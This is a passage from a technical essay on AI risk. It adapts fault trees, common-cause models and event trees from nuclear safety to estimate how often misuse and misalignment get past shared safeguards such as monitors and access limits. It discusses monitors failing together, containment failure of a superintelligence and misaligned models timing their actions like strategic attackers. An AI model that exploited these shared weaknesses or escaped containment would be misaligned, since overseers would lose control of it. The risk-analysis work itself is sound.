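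To guard against this, NASA tells analysts to keep breaking events down until they reach the dependencies between systems or the events for which they have failure data, whichever is more detailed. An AI developer with a good record of how often its monitor fails would still need to break that failure down further, because the record doesn't show how many of those failures also take down the access limit. If analysts suspect shared causes but can't name them, they can use a parameter such as the beta factor instead.

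The same error can arise when one team assesses misuse and another assesses misalignment, each using its own tree that includes B1 and B2. With the original figures, the misuse team correctly gets 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the misalignment team correctly gets 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Combining these as independent gives a chance of serious harm of about 0.0015, which is nearly right. But it gives a chance of only 0.001 × 0.0005, or one in two million, that both threats lead to harm in the same year. The correct figure is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000, which is 100 times higher. The threats themselves are independent, but barriers that are down for one are down for the other too.

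### The limits of a plain tree

An AND gate takes no account of order, so the tree can't distinguish misuse that leads to misalignment from misalignment that leads to misuse.

Partial failures are also awkward to represent in a fault tree. In NASA's example, "valve does not open" is a simple event, but a valve can be partly open to any degree. A monitor that catches nine out of ten harmful actions raises the same difficulty. The running example avoids this by assuming that each barrier either holds all year or fails. An analyst could add basic events for several degrees of failure, but the tree would be bigger and need more estimates.

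Fault trees have a similar problem with severity, because a top event either happens or doesn't. Analysts can address this by drawing more than one tree. NASA recounts that analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three, one for each kind of accident they wanted to rule out. In the running example, the top event of a second tree could be harm from both threats together, which is (U and A) and B1 and B2. Under independence, its probability is the 0.00005 calculated above.

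For amplification, the most important limit is that gates represent events causing other events, whereas misuse might only make misalignment more likely. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) uses a workaround in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* for attacks that succeed only some of the time. An AND gate joins the attack to an extra random event whose probability is the attack's chance of success.

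To apply this here, suppose that misuse causes misalignment, and that P(A | U) is 0.15 while P(A | not U) is still 0.05. Misalignment can then arise in two ways. It can occur regardless of misuse, with probability 0.05, or it can result from U combined with a new basic event T, "misuse makes the model misaligned". T needs a probability of about 0.105, since 1 − (0.95 × 0.895) ≈ 0.15.

Adding T to the tree for harm from both threats triples the probability, from 0.00005 to 0.00015, but adding it to the original tree makes no difference. The new combination {U, T, B1, B2} isn't a minimal cut set there, because {U, B1, B2} is already enough to cause serious harm. The probability of serious harm stays at 0.00145 however high P(A | U) goes. It also stays the same if misaligned models recruit malicious users who would otherwise have done nothing. In both cases one threat has already occurred, and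 the OR gate needs only one.

The interaction between the two threats is unimportant only if harm from both is no worse than harm from one and neither threat weakens a barrier. Otherwise, the fault tree needs another top event or another branch. Without that addition, an analyst could measure P(A | U) perfectly, put it into the tree and still wrongly conclude that the interaction is unimportant.

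The workaround is also rather artificial. Nobody can observe T directly, and its probability is just whatever value gives the correct P(A | U). An event tree doesn't need this workaround, because the probability of a branch can depend on earlier events.

### Gates that depend on time

Engineers soon found such limits when analyzing ordinary machines. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that plain fault trees couldn't express common arrangements such as spare parts that take over when the main part fails. The best-known extension is the dynamic fault tree, whose gates can depend on when events happen.

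The output of a priority-AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur in a set order. With U first and A second, the gate would pick out years in which misuse came before misalignment. If the two were independent and each was equally likely to occur at any time of year, misuse would come first in half of the years with both, or 0.10 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.0025 of all years. If misuse causes misalignment, it should come first in well over half of the years with both. Incident dates could therefore help to distinguish this causal link from a shared cause such as a rushed release, which gives no reason for misuse to come first.

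Dynamic fault trees also have spare gates, which represent backups that may be less likely to fail while idle, and functional-dependency gates, in which one trigger event makes several components fail at once. The bad update S could be such a trigger, but a plain tree already handles S correctly if the analyst treats it as one event.

Dynamic gates make the calculation harder, and NASA had software called Galileo written to solve trees that contain them. These trees also require data on timing, which is even scarcer for AI than data on probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg points out that the creators of dynamic trees with attackers described the gates only informally and left the details to a computer model. This makes it hard to tell whether the resulting figure is the one the analyst wanted.

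### Attackers and accidents in one tree

Industries whose machines can fail by accident or sabotage already face something like the combination of misuse and misalignment. *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (2009), by Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian, was an early attempt to put both kinds of cause in one diagram. Attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, feed into some of the component failures in an ordinary fault tree, and every event has a probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg calls this approach straightforward to implement but unable to capture more complicated interactions.

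Later attack-fault trees treat attack steps and accidental failures as two kinds of basic event under the same gates. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's illustration, a bank robber needs a disabled alarm and an open vault. The robber can hack the alarm or exploit a power cut, which might be an accident or part of the attack. The vault might be open because the robber cracked it or because someone forgot to close it.

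It is debatable whether a deliberate attack should have a probability at all. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) makes this point about the fault trees that Brooke and Paige adapted for security in 2003. Brooke and Paige recommended using the tree to work out how a system could fail, without calculating how likely that was. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead gives accidental failures a probability and attack steps a cost, then asks how high a probability of failure an attacker can achieve on a given budget.

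His worked example has two components, and the system shuts down if it loses either. Each component has an AND gate whose inputs are a random fault with probability 0.5 and an attack that costs 10 units. An attacker who must choose in advance can attack one component, for a 0.5 chance of shutdown at a cost of 10, or both, for a 0.75 chance at a cost of 20. An attacker who can see the faults before choosing needs to attack only one faulty component. The chance of shutdown is then 0.75, at a cost of at most 10 units and an average of 7.5, because a quarter of the time there are no faults and no reason to attack.

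Both attackers face the same gates and fault probabilities, but the second does better because its attacks depend on the faults. In the running example, a malicious user who could tell when the monitor was down, and acted only then, would create the same kind of dependence between U and B1. The risk could then rise even if P(U) and the monitor's failure rate both stayed at 0.10.

Attack-fault trees still require analysts to look for shared causes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg assumes that the accidental failures are independent of one another, "as is standard in fault tree analysis", so the tree must include any cause shared by several of them as a separate event.

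He also applies the method to an oil pipeline. Without an attack, the chance of a leak within a year is 0.0021. An attacker with 541 units of attack time can raise it to 0.054, and one with 546 units can make a leak certain. If misuse of AI has thresholds like this, a small improvement in attackers' abilities could make a single figure for P(U) badly outdated.

Misuse fits easily into such a tree as an attack step. Misalignment is harder to place. A misaligned model may choose when to act, as a human attacker does, so it differs from an ordinary accident. But nobody knows the model's goals or what it gives up by taking an action, which makes it hard to model as just another attack step. Treating the model as a second attacker seems better if it is capable of strategy, and treating it as a random failure may be adequate if it isn't. The tree can also include defenses, as in *Safety and Security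 Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025).

The two threats can also hinder each other. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse needs a fairly obedient system, so misalignment could make it harder. Researchers who study safety and security together call this antagonism. A fault tree with only AND and OR gates can't represent it, because in such a tree an extra failure never makes the system safer. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg notes that a NOT gate can represent it.

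### A fault tree for superintelligence

An early application of fault trees to AI catastrophe came from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. They consider only a superintelligence that arises when a first "seed" AI improves itself repeatedly, a process they call takeoff. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

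- Superintelligence from takeoff is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Lower layers break some of these down further. The tree mostly covers misalignment, but it includes something close to misuse as one of five reasons why human attempts to make the goals safe might fail. Barrett and Baum call it "adversary failure", and the adversary could be a rogue member of the development team, a rival project, a misguided governing body or another AI.

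The fault trees use unusual gates labeled "AND/OR?" where it is unclear whether one safety measure would be enough or several must all work. For example, if two independent measures each have a 0.10 probability of failing, the combined failure probability is 0.01 if either measure is enough but 0.19 if both must work.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, so they make no numerical assumption about independence. They also draw arrows from possible interventions to the events those interventions influence. One intervention, review boards for risky research, influences several events, and its effect on each can differ. It is therefore a shared cause of safety, although it changes the probabilities of those events without determining whether they happen.

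But their text describes dependencies that the tree leaves out. A fast takeoff appears only in the containment branch, but they explain that people can train an AI toward safe goals during takeoff only if the takeoff is slow. A fast takeoff would therefore make failure more likely in both branches. Timing can also affect the two branches in opposite directions. A seed AI built earlier might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but its developers would have had less time to make it safe.

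Barrett and Baum think established methods can be applied to superintelligence, because the risk still consists of events and conditions involving people and their technology. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more doubtful. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way, and an AI can find ways to fail that no diagram includes. Barrett and Baum include catch-all events such as "other failure", which keep the logic complete but don't help estimate a probability. The objection seems stronger against using a tree to calculate a precise total probability than against using it to find shared causes.

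Numbers came a year later. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the tree to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on superintelligence. They set three of the six probabilities to 1 for convenience and estimated the other three from each man's arguments:

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right |
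|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues stress that they made these estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration. They state that because all the gates are AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. But AND gates alone don't justify multiplying the probabilities. The product is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the conditions before it, and the paper doesn't establish either.

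Baum and colleagues assume independence a second time when they combine Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates. Giving each man equal weight, they average the two figures for each condition and then multiply the averages, which gives 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725, or about 0.26. This assumes that Bostrom being right about one condition is no evidence that he is right about the others. If whoever is right about one is right about all three, the result is the average of the two men's products, about 0.31. Baum and colleagues have a reason to treat the questions separately, since they find Goertzel more plausible on the first two and Bostrom on the third, but opinions about related questions can still be dependent, just as failures can.

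They also discuss a case in which the conditions are linked. Strict confinement, such as cutting the AI off from the internet, should make containment less likely to fail. But it might limit the AI's chances to learn human values, which would make attempts to make its goals safe more likely to fail. They leave the size of this tradeoff to future work. As an illustration using the equal-weight figures, if confinement lowered the probability that containment fails from 0.55 to 0.40 but raised the probability that attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail from 0.65 to 0.80, the risk would fall from 0.26 to 0.23. An analyst who changed only the containment figure would expect a risk of 0.19.

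## Beta-factor and other common-cause models

A fault tree handles a shared cause correctly once an analyst has named it, as with the faulty update that disabled both barriers. But nobody can name every shared cause in advance. Two safeguards might fail together because one overworked team configured both, or because their designers made the same wrong guess about what a dangerous request looks like. Nuclear engineers account for unnamed causes with a parameter that represents all of them. The simplest such parameter is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for reactor safety systems with built-in spares.

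### One failure probability in two parts

In the beta-factor model, a barrier fails with probability Q, either from a cause that affects it alone or from a shared cause that also makes its partner fail. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of Q that comes from shared causes. The barrier therefore fails from a shared cause with probability βQ and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)Q.

If two barriers have the same Q and β, there are two ways for both to fail. A shared cause can take them both down, with probability βQ. Or each can fail from a cause of its own. These separate causes are independent, so here it is correct to multiply, which gives ((1 − β)Q)². Adding the two possibilities gives the model:

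P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The result is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare years in which a shared cause strikes and both barriers would have failed anyway. With the running example's Q of 0.10 and its 0.145 chance of at least one threat, the illustrative results are:

| β | Both barriers fail | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0015 (1 in 690) |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0026 (1 in 380) |
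| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.0038 (1 in 260) |

The bottom row matches the fault tree that contained the faulty update, because a β of 0.2 splits a Q of 0.10 into the same 0.02 for the shared cause and 0.08 for independent failures. Unlike β, the tree also shows what the shared cause is.

As with Ana's and Ben's records, testing each barrier separately can't show which row is right.

Shared causes also matter more as the barriers get better. Suppose improving both barriers lowers Q from 0.10 to 0.01, while β stays at 0.1. If the barriers were independent, the chance that both fail would drop by a factor of 100. In the beta-factor model it drops from 0.018 to 0.0011, a factor of about 17. The model's joint failure probability is therefore less than twice the independent prediction before the improvement and about eleven times the independent prediction afterward.

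### Why extra barriers stop helping

For a larger number of barriers, n, the model becomes ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ. The first term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the second doesn't change. These are the illustrative figures for a Q of 0.10:

| Number of barriers | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

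The chance that all the barriers fail never drops below βQ, which is 0.01 here, no matter how many the developer adds. Two fully independent barriers would achieve the same 0.01. A developer who already has three barriers would gain almost nothing from a fourth, but could nearly halve the remaining risk by halving β.

This floor assumes that a shared cause disables every barrier in the group and that each new barrier is of the same kind as the old ones. A barrier with a different design, run by different people, might survive the shared cause. The model is therefore a reason to vary safeguards, not to have fewer of them.

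### Larger groups

With three or more barriers, a shared cause may disable only some of them. The multiple Greek letter model represents this with more parameters. β is still the fraction of a barrier's failures that involve at least one other barrier, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of those shared failures that involve at least two others. Groups of four also need δ (delta), and so on.

Suppose three barriers each have a Q of 0.10, with β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5. One shared cause takes down all three with probability βγQ, or 0.005. Each particular pair fails from a cause shared by just those two with probability ½β(1 − γ)Q, or 0.0025. The half is there because each barrier belongs to two pairs. Each barrier also fails from its own causes with probability 0.09. All three then fail with a probability of about

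0.09³ + (3 × 0.09 × 0.0025) + 0.005 = 0.0064

The middle term covers two barriers failing together while the third fails separately. The beta-factor model gave 0.0107 for three barriers because it in effect sets γ to 1. It therefore overestimates the probability that large groups of barriers all fail, by an amount that depends on γ, which is harder to measure than β.

The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu introduced in 1987, describes the same situation in a way that suits record keeping. Its parameters are fractions of failure events, where one event can involve several components. In a group of m components, α₁ is the fraction of events in which exactly one component fails, α₂ the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on up to αₘ. If nₖ is the number of recorded events with exactly k failures, the basic estimate is

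αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose a developer with two barriers has recorded 100 failure events. In 90 of them one barrier failed, and in 10 both did. Then α₂ is 10/100, or 0.10. The same events include 110 barrier failures, 20 of which were shared, so one could also argue for a β of 20/110, or 0.18.

The right figure depends on how the developer tested the barriers. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) gives one formula for components tested together and another for components tested at staggered times. If the developer always tests both barriers at once, β is 0.18. If the tests alternate, and a failure in one barrier prompts an immediate check of the other, a shared fault has twice as many chances to be detected. The same count of ten then implies that a shared cause is half as likely, and β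 is 0.10. With a Q of 0.10, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.025 if they are tested together and 0.018 if the tests alternate. AI developers who want to estimate β from their own tests would therefore need to record the test schedule as well as the results.

### What counts as a shared cause

A single cause can affect two components only if something connects them, which engineers call a coupling factor. Two pumps might share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew, written procedures or a damp room. If a crew member fits a part wrongly, the mistake is the cause, and the shared crew is the coupling factor that lets it affect both pumps. Similarly, two AI monitors might run on the same underlying model, learn from the same examples or depend on the same reviewers. Researchers have begun to measure how often such monitors fail on the same cases.

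Whether a particular failure had a shared cause is often debatable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued about this with power companies for years, because the answer affects how seriously it treats a fault its inspectors find. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination Process* (2018) gives the example of an emergency diesel generator that would not start because paint had stuck two moving parts together. Nobody had recently painted the plant's other generator, so a company could reasonably call the failure isolated.

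The NRC disagrees because it defines the cause more broadly, as the failure to check that a generator still works after maintenance. Staff had skipped this check after painting the generator. The plant's rules required it after any maintenance on either generator, so the same lapse could have disabled the other one, perhaps through a different fault.

The broad definition seems right for AI safeguards too, since two failures with one organizational cause may look nothing alike. An investigator could define the cause of the Anthropic incidents of 2026 as the one wrong setting that gave models internet access, or as a failure to check settings before a test. The second definition would lead the investigator to ask which other safeguards depended on unchecked settings. But if investigators define causes as broadly as "poor management", almost any two failures share a cause, and the category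 stops being useful.

The NRC also accounts for failures that could have happened but didn't. If one generator fails and the other works, its analysts keep the second generator's normal probability of failure in the calculation. Otherwise every event that stopped short of core damage would seem to have carried no risk. An analyst who applied this rule to the July 2026 test incident would estimate how often a maintainer in that position would have accepted the malicious code, even though this maintainer refused it.

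### Where nuclear engineers get their numbers

The US nuclear industry has a database in which analysts code each failure by its cause and coupling factor. They also give each event a timing score of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, based on whether the failures were close enough in time to count as one event. Ma and colleagues counted 434 common-cause events in this database across all component types, of which only 25 involved emergency diesel generators. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives the period for the 434 events as 1997 to 2020, so the whole industry recorded about one shared generator failure a year.

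The coding of causes is also unreliable. Wishart and colleagues found events for which the common-cause record and the records of the individual failures listed different causes. In one case, the common-cause record listed an installation error, while the individual records listed an inadequate procedure. Part of the problem is that analysts must choose a single cause. In one standard example, a pump fails after humid air from a steam leak reaches its controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed properly. Analysts usually record the most visible cause, in this case humidity, although it may be little help in deciding what to fix.

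Even the definition of a failure is in some doubt. About a third of the common-cause events from 2006 to 2020 involved instruments whose settings had drifted out of tolerance. Wishart and colleagues suspect that in many of these events the equipment had breached a technical limit but would still have worked, and they suggest excluding those events. AI developers would similarly have to decide whether a monitor has failed if it flags a harmful action a minute late.

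Since most types of component have few shared failures on record, engineers don't rely on the raw counts. They start with a generic prior, which is an estimate based on many types of component, and update it with whatever records exist for the type in question. The generic prior for two components puts α₂ at 0.0205, meaning that about one failure event in 50 takes down both. To see how the updating works, suppose that engineers give this prior as much weight as 50 observed events. They then record ten failures of a new type of valve, one of which was shared. The raw estimate of α₂ would be 0.10, but the updated estimate is

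((0.0205 × 50) + 1) / (50 + 10) = 0.034

The weight and the valve records here are illustrative. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the prior. Relying on the prior is sensible for a valve, which probably resembles other valves, but using 0.0205 for two AI monitors would be arbitrary.

A developer could instead use only its own records, but short records can be badly misleading. Suppose one failure event in ten, on average, disables both barriers. A developer that has seen 20 failure events would have a 12% chance of having seen no shared ones, and would then estimate α₂ as zero.

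Analysts can also estimate β by scoring a design against a checklist, such as the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They award points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies, staff training and independent testing, and the total score determines β. This method needs no failure records, and the points go to measures that should reduce shared failures. But the points are based on engineers' judgment about industrial equipment, and the resulting β can only fall between 0.5% and 10%. Two AI monitors built on the same model could easily share far more than 10% of their failures. An AI version would need its own scale, tested against measured failures.

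### Separating the causes

An average value of β or α₂ mixes causes that behave very differently. In 2021, Ma and colleagues recommended a model that calculates a separate alpha factor for each cause. The overall figure is then a weighted average:

αₖ = γ₁αₖ,₁ + γ₂αₖ,₂ + …

Here αₖ,ᵢ is the alpha factor for cause i, and γᵢ is the fraction of all failure events that come from that cause. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the multiple Greek letter model.)

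Suppose that 80 out of 100 barrier failures come from random software glitches, and one of these disables both barriers. The other 20 come from mistakes by the staff who configure the barriers, and four of these disable both. For glitches, α₂ is 1/80, or 0.0125. For staff mistakes, it is 4/20, or 0.20. The overall figure is (0.8 × 0.0125) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.05, which is four times the figure for glitches and a quarter of the figure for staff mistakes. If the developer finds that a monitor failed because of a staff mistake, it has much more reason to worry about the other barrier than it would if it relied on the overall figure.

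Wishart and colleagues, from the power industry's research institute and the reactor company Westinghouse, reviewed the method in 2026 and found that dividing a small dataset by cause leaves very little data in each part. They measure uncertainty with an error factor, which is roughly the ratio of the highest plausible value to the middle estimate. About a quarter of the entries had an error factor above 20, and 5% had one above 10,000. They suggest treating anything above 20 as undetermined and asking experts for an estimate instead. If decades of records from a well-monitored industry can't support this much detail, AI developers are unlikely to get it from incident counts soon.

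Extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake, did stand out, with an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the generic figure. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures don't belong in a common-cause parameter. The debris forces the plant to shut down and also disables equipment needed to shut down safely, so an analyst should model the equipment failures as consequences of the debris. Leaving them in the parameter spreads them over all accidents, including those with no problem at the water intake. Removing them would also make the equipment look more reliable, which benefits plant owners, so it is justified only if analysts account for the same failures elsewhere in the model. Wishart and colleagues accept this and say that doing it may take further research.

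If a skilled attacker can defeat both the monitor and the access limit, the joint failure of these barriers is also a consequence of U, not a coincidence. The analyst should then give the barriers a higher joint failure probability in years with misuse than in years with only misalignment. A single β for both kinds of year would hide this difference. Attackers can also change β by looking for weaknesses that the barriers share.

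### How well the models fit AI barriers

The beta-factor family works best for nearly interchangeable components, such as three copies of one classifier or two monitors built on the same model. These components have about the same Q, and it makes little difference which fails first.

The running example has a monitor and an access limit, which are less alike. Ma and colleagues note that the alpha-factor models can't handle components with different failure probabilities. Suppose the monitor fails with probability 0.10 and the access limit with probability 0.01. Applying a β of 0.2 to the monitor gives a probability of 0.02 for failures from shared causes, which is impossible because it is twice the access limit's total probability of failure. Applying the same β to the access limit gives 0.002, which is possible, but then shared causes account for only 2% of the monitor's failures, so the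 two barriers need different values of β.

Nuclear practice is also least developed for common-cause failures across different systems, which are the ones AI developers most need to model. Analysts normally apply these parameters only within a group of similar components in one system, such as a plant's emergency generators. The NRC says that shared causes such as bad maintenance can obviously affect more than one system, but that modeling this is beyond current practice and data. It acknowledges that leaving it out may make the risk look too low. A developer that follows defense in depth deliberately chooses barriers that work in different ways, so if it copied nuclear practice exactly, it would give those barriers no shared parameter.

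The NRC explains that the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models don't require components to fail at the same moment, only within the same mission time, which is the period for which the plant needs them, often 24 hours. AI safeguards have no such natural period. The running example uses a whole year, which is clearly too long. If the monitor is down in March and the access limit is down in June, both have failed during the year, but at no time could a harmful action have passed them both. An analyst could avoid this problem by reading Q as the fraction of the year for which a barrier is down. With a Q of 0.10, each barrier is down for about 36 days. Independent outages would overlap for about four days on average, while outages with a shared cause might overlap for all 36.

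Two other limits are harder to get around. The first is that β can't be negative, because a shared cause can't have a negative probability. As long as each barrier is more likely to hold than to fail, the model never puts the probability that both fail below Q². It therefore can't represent failures that make each other less likely, as would happen if Ben set out early whenever Ana expected trouble. An AI developer's barriers might depend on each other in this way if its reviewers paid closer attention whenever they knew the automatic monitor was down.

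Common-cause models also cannot represent one failure causing another. Suppose that the monitor also tells the access limit which connections to block, so that a broken monitor leaves the access limit open. An analyst could choose a β that gives the correct probability of both failing, but the model would still be wrong about the effect of fixing the monitor. Because it treats the two failures as effects of a shared cause, it implies that the access limit would fail as often as before even if the monitor were perfectly reliable, when fixing the monitor would actually prevent some of those failures.

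### A shared shock for unlike threats

Misuse and misalignment are even less alike than the two barriers, because they have different probabilities and mostly different causes. A 1967 model by the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin fits them better. It assumes that independent shocks arrive at random, and that each shock triggers only the first event, only the second, or both. The model allows the two events to have different probabilities.

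In its original form, each type of shock arrives at a constant rate, and the probability that none of a given type has arrived by time t is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate. For a single year, it is enough to know the probability that each type of shock arrives at all. Suppose that a shared shock, perhaps the theft of the model's weights, has a probability s of 0.02. Misuse arises from its own causes with probability 0.08, and misalignment from its own with probability 0.03. These figures are illustrative, and they replace the earlier values of P(U) and P(A | not U). Each threat fails to occur only if neither the shared shock nor its own cause arrives:

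- P(U) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.92) = 0.0984
- P(A) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.0494

Both threats occur if the shared shock arrives, or if it doesn't but both separate causes do:

P(U and A) = 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.08 × 0.03) = 0.0224

Multiplying the marginal probabilities would give 0.0984 × 0.0494 = 0.0049, which is too low by a factor of more than four.

The shared shock accounts for about 20% of the probability of misuse but 40% of the probability of misalignment, because misalignment is rarer. The chance of misalignment in a year with misuse is 0.0224/0.0984, or 0.23, while the chance of misuse in a year with misalignment is 0.0224/0.0494, or 0.45. The beta-factor model would have required these two conditional probabilities to be equal.

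For the same marginal probabilities, a shared shock concentrates the threats in fewer years, so the chance of at least one threat is 0.125, compared with 0.143 if the threats were independent. Whether the shock raises the total risk therefore depends on how much worse it is to face both threats at once, and on whether the shock also weakens the barriers.

The model's main weakness is that a shared shock always causes both events, and at the same moment. The timing doesn't matter if the analyst only asks what happened during the year, but the certainty does, because a thief might never use the stolen model, and the model might behave well for the thief. The binomial failure rate model, a variant that William Vesely published in 1977, lets each component survive a shock with some probability. The rushed release in the earlier example worked in much the same way, raising the probabilities of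 misuse and misalignment without guaranteeing either.

Ma and colleagues considered a more flexible alternative, the general dependency model. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows leading to it. Each cause has a probability of being present and a coupling strength, the chance that a cause present at one component is also present at the other. Each component has its own fragility, the chance that it fails if the cause is present.

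This model suits a monitor and an access limit quite well. Suppose that rushed configuration affects each barrier with probability 0.10, and that the coupling strength is 0.8. A rushed configuration makes the monitor fail half the time and the access limit fail a fifth of the time. Both fail from the same rush with probability 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008. This cause makes the monitor fail with probability 0.05 and the access limit with probability 0.02, so multiplying the two as if they were independent would give 0.001. These figures are again illustrative.

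Ma and colleagues decided against the general dependency model because it would have needed new software and a great deal of data, and some of its parameters may be impossible to observe. The need for new software is a problem for modeling a power plant with thousands of components, but hardly one for a model with four events. The data requirement is at least as serious a problem for AI as for power plants.

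Shock models can also need too many parameters. A complete shock model of the running example would have a separate shock for every combination of U, A, B1 and B2. With fifteen shocks, it would need as many numbers as a full description. An analyst has to decide which shocks to leave out, which amounts to assuming that those shocks never happen.

### Counting each cause once

To combine these methods, nuclear analysts put every dependence they know about into the fault tree or event tree as its own event, and use the common-cause parameter only for the rest. The NRC gives the example of safety systems that rely on the same supporting system, such as a power supply. The trees include this dependence directly because it is part of the plant's design. The parameter covers causes that the trees leave out, such as poor maintenance. Wishart and colleagues report that, for the same reason, the industry's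 coding rules exclude failures from the common-cause records if a plant's risk model should already include the dependence behind them.

An analyst who ignores the rule can count the same cause twice. Suppose a developer's records give a Q of 0.10 and a β of 0.2, and faulty updates caused every shared failure on record. The analyst correctly adds faulty updates to the fault tree with a probability of 0.02, which leaves each barrier with a 0.08 chance of failing from other causes. The chance that both barriers fail is then 0.026. But if the analyst also applies the β of 0.2 to the remaining 0.08, the result rises to 0.040, because the tree already includes the shared failures that β adds.

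Now suppose that faulty updates caused only three quarters of the shared failures. The update should then go into the tree with a probability of 0.015. Each barrier has a remaining failure probability of 0.085, of which 0.005 comes from shared causes that nobody has identified. The β for the remainder is therefore 0.005/0.085, or about 0.06. The chance that both barriers fail is

0.015 + 0.985 × (0.08² + 0.005) = 0.026

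The total does not change, because the analyst has only moved part of it from the parameter to a named event.

For AI, the named causes would include stolen weights, rushed releases, switched-off filters and any component that two barriers both rely on. A residual β could then cover remaining causes, such as blind spots shared by the people who built the barriers. Before using a β from someone else's experiment, an analyst would have to find out which of the named causes were present in that experiment.

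Naming a cause also makes the model more useful for decisions. If the developer in this example found a way to prevent faulty updates, the analyst could set the probability of a faulty update to zero, and the chance that both barriers fail would drop from 0.026 to about 0.011. With a single β of 0.2 for all shared causes, the analyst couldn't tell how much that chance should fall.

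## Event trees and the order of events

An event tree follows events forward in time, so it can easily show misuse happening first and making misalignment more likely. This is hard to show with a plain fault tree or a common-cause parameter.

### From a first event to the possible outcomes

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe. It then splits at a series of headings, which are questions about what happens next, usually whether a particular safety system works. Every path through the tree ends at an outcome, or end state. According to the University of Idaho's *Event trees*, the method is most effective for accidents where several safeguards are in place.

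*PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), a course on probabilistic risk assessment for the NRC, includes a small event tree for a reactor accident. The tree has four headings: whether the reactor shuts down, whether the first emergency pump works, whether the second one works, and whether the plant can remove the remaining heat. Four yes-or-no questions could give sixteen paths, but this tree has only six after what analysts call pruning. If the first pump works, the plant doesn't need the second. If both pumps fail, the plant is damaged whether or not the heat removal works. If the reactor doesn't shut down, the analysis moves to another tree.

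To find the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. For three events in a row:

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y)

This is the rule from the shop example with one more event, so each probability is conditional on all the earlier events on the path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a short chain of this kind from Wisakanto and colleagues. The chain multiplies together the probability that an AI capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it.

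Another of Calley and Knudsen's trees shows how much a conditional probability can matter. Operators have to close a valve, and if they fail, they can close a second valve instead. They fail at the first valve with probability 0.006. If they fail at the first, they fail at the second with probability 0.15, which is 25 times as high. The path with both failures therefore has a probability of about 0.0009. If the failures were independent and each had probability 0.006, the path would have a probability of about 0.00004.

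Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI. Its initiating event is the release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The headings are whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defenses detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. This tree covers only misuse, but misalignment can also be a heading.

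### The combined case as an event tree

In the running example, suppose that misuse raises the probability of misalignment from 0.05 to 0.30. Suppose also that both barriers fail with probability 0.02 if they face one threat and 0.20 if they face two. The first barrier figure is about what the beta-factor model gives for a Q of 0.10 and a β of 0.12. All these figures are illustrative, and the tree covers one year:

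- Misuse (0.10)
  - Misalignment (0.30), both barriers fail (0.20): harm 0.0060
  - No misalignment (0.70), both barriers fail (0.02): harm 0.0014
- No misuse (0.90)
  - Misalignment (0.05), both barriers fail (0.02): harm 0.0009
  - No misalignment (0.95): no threat, so no harm

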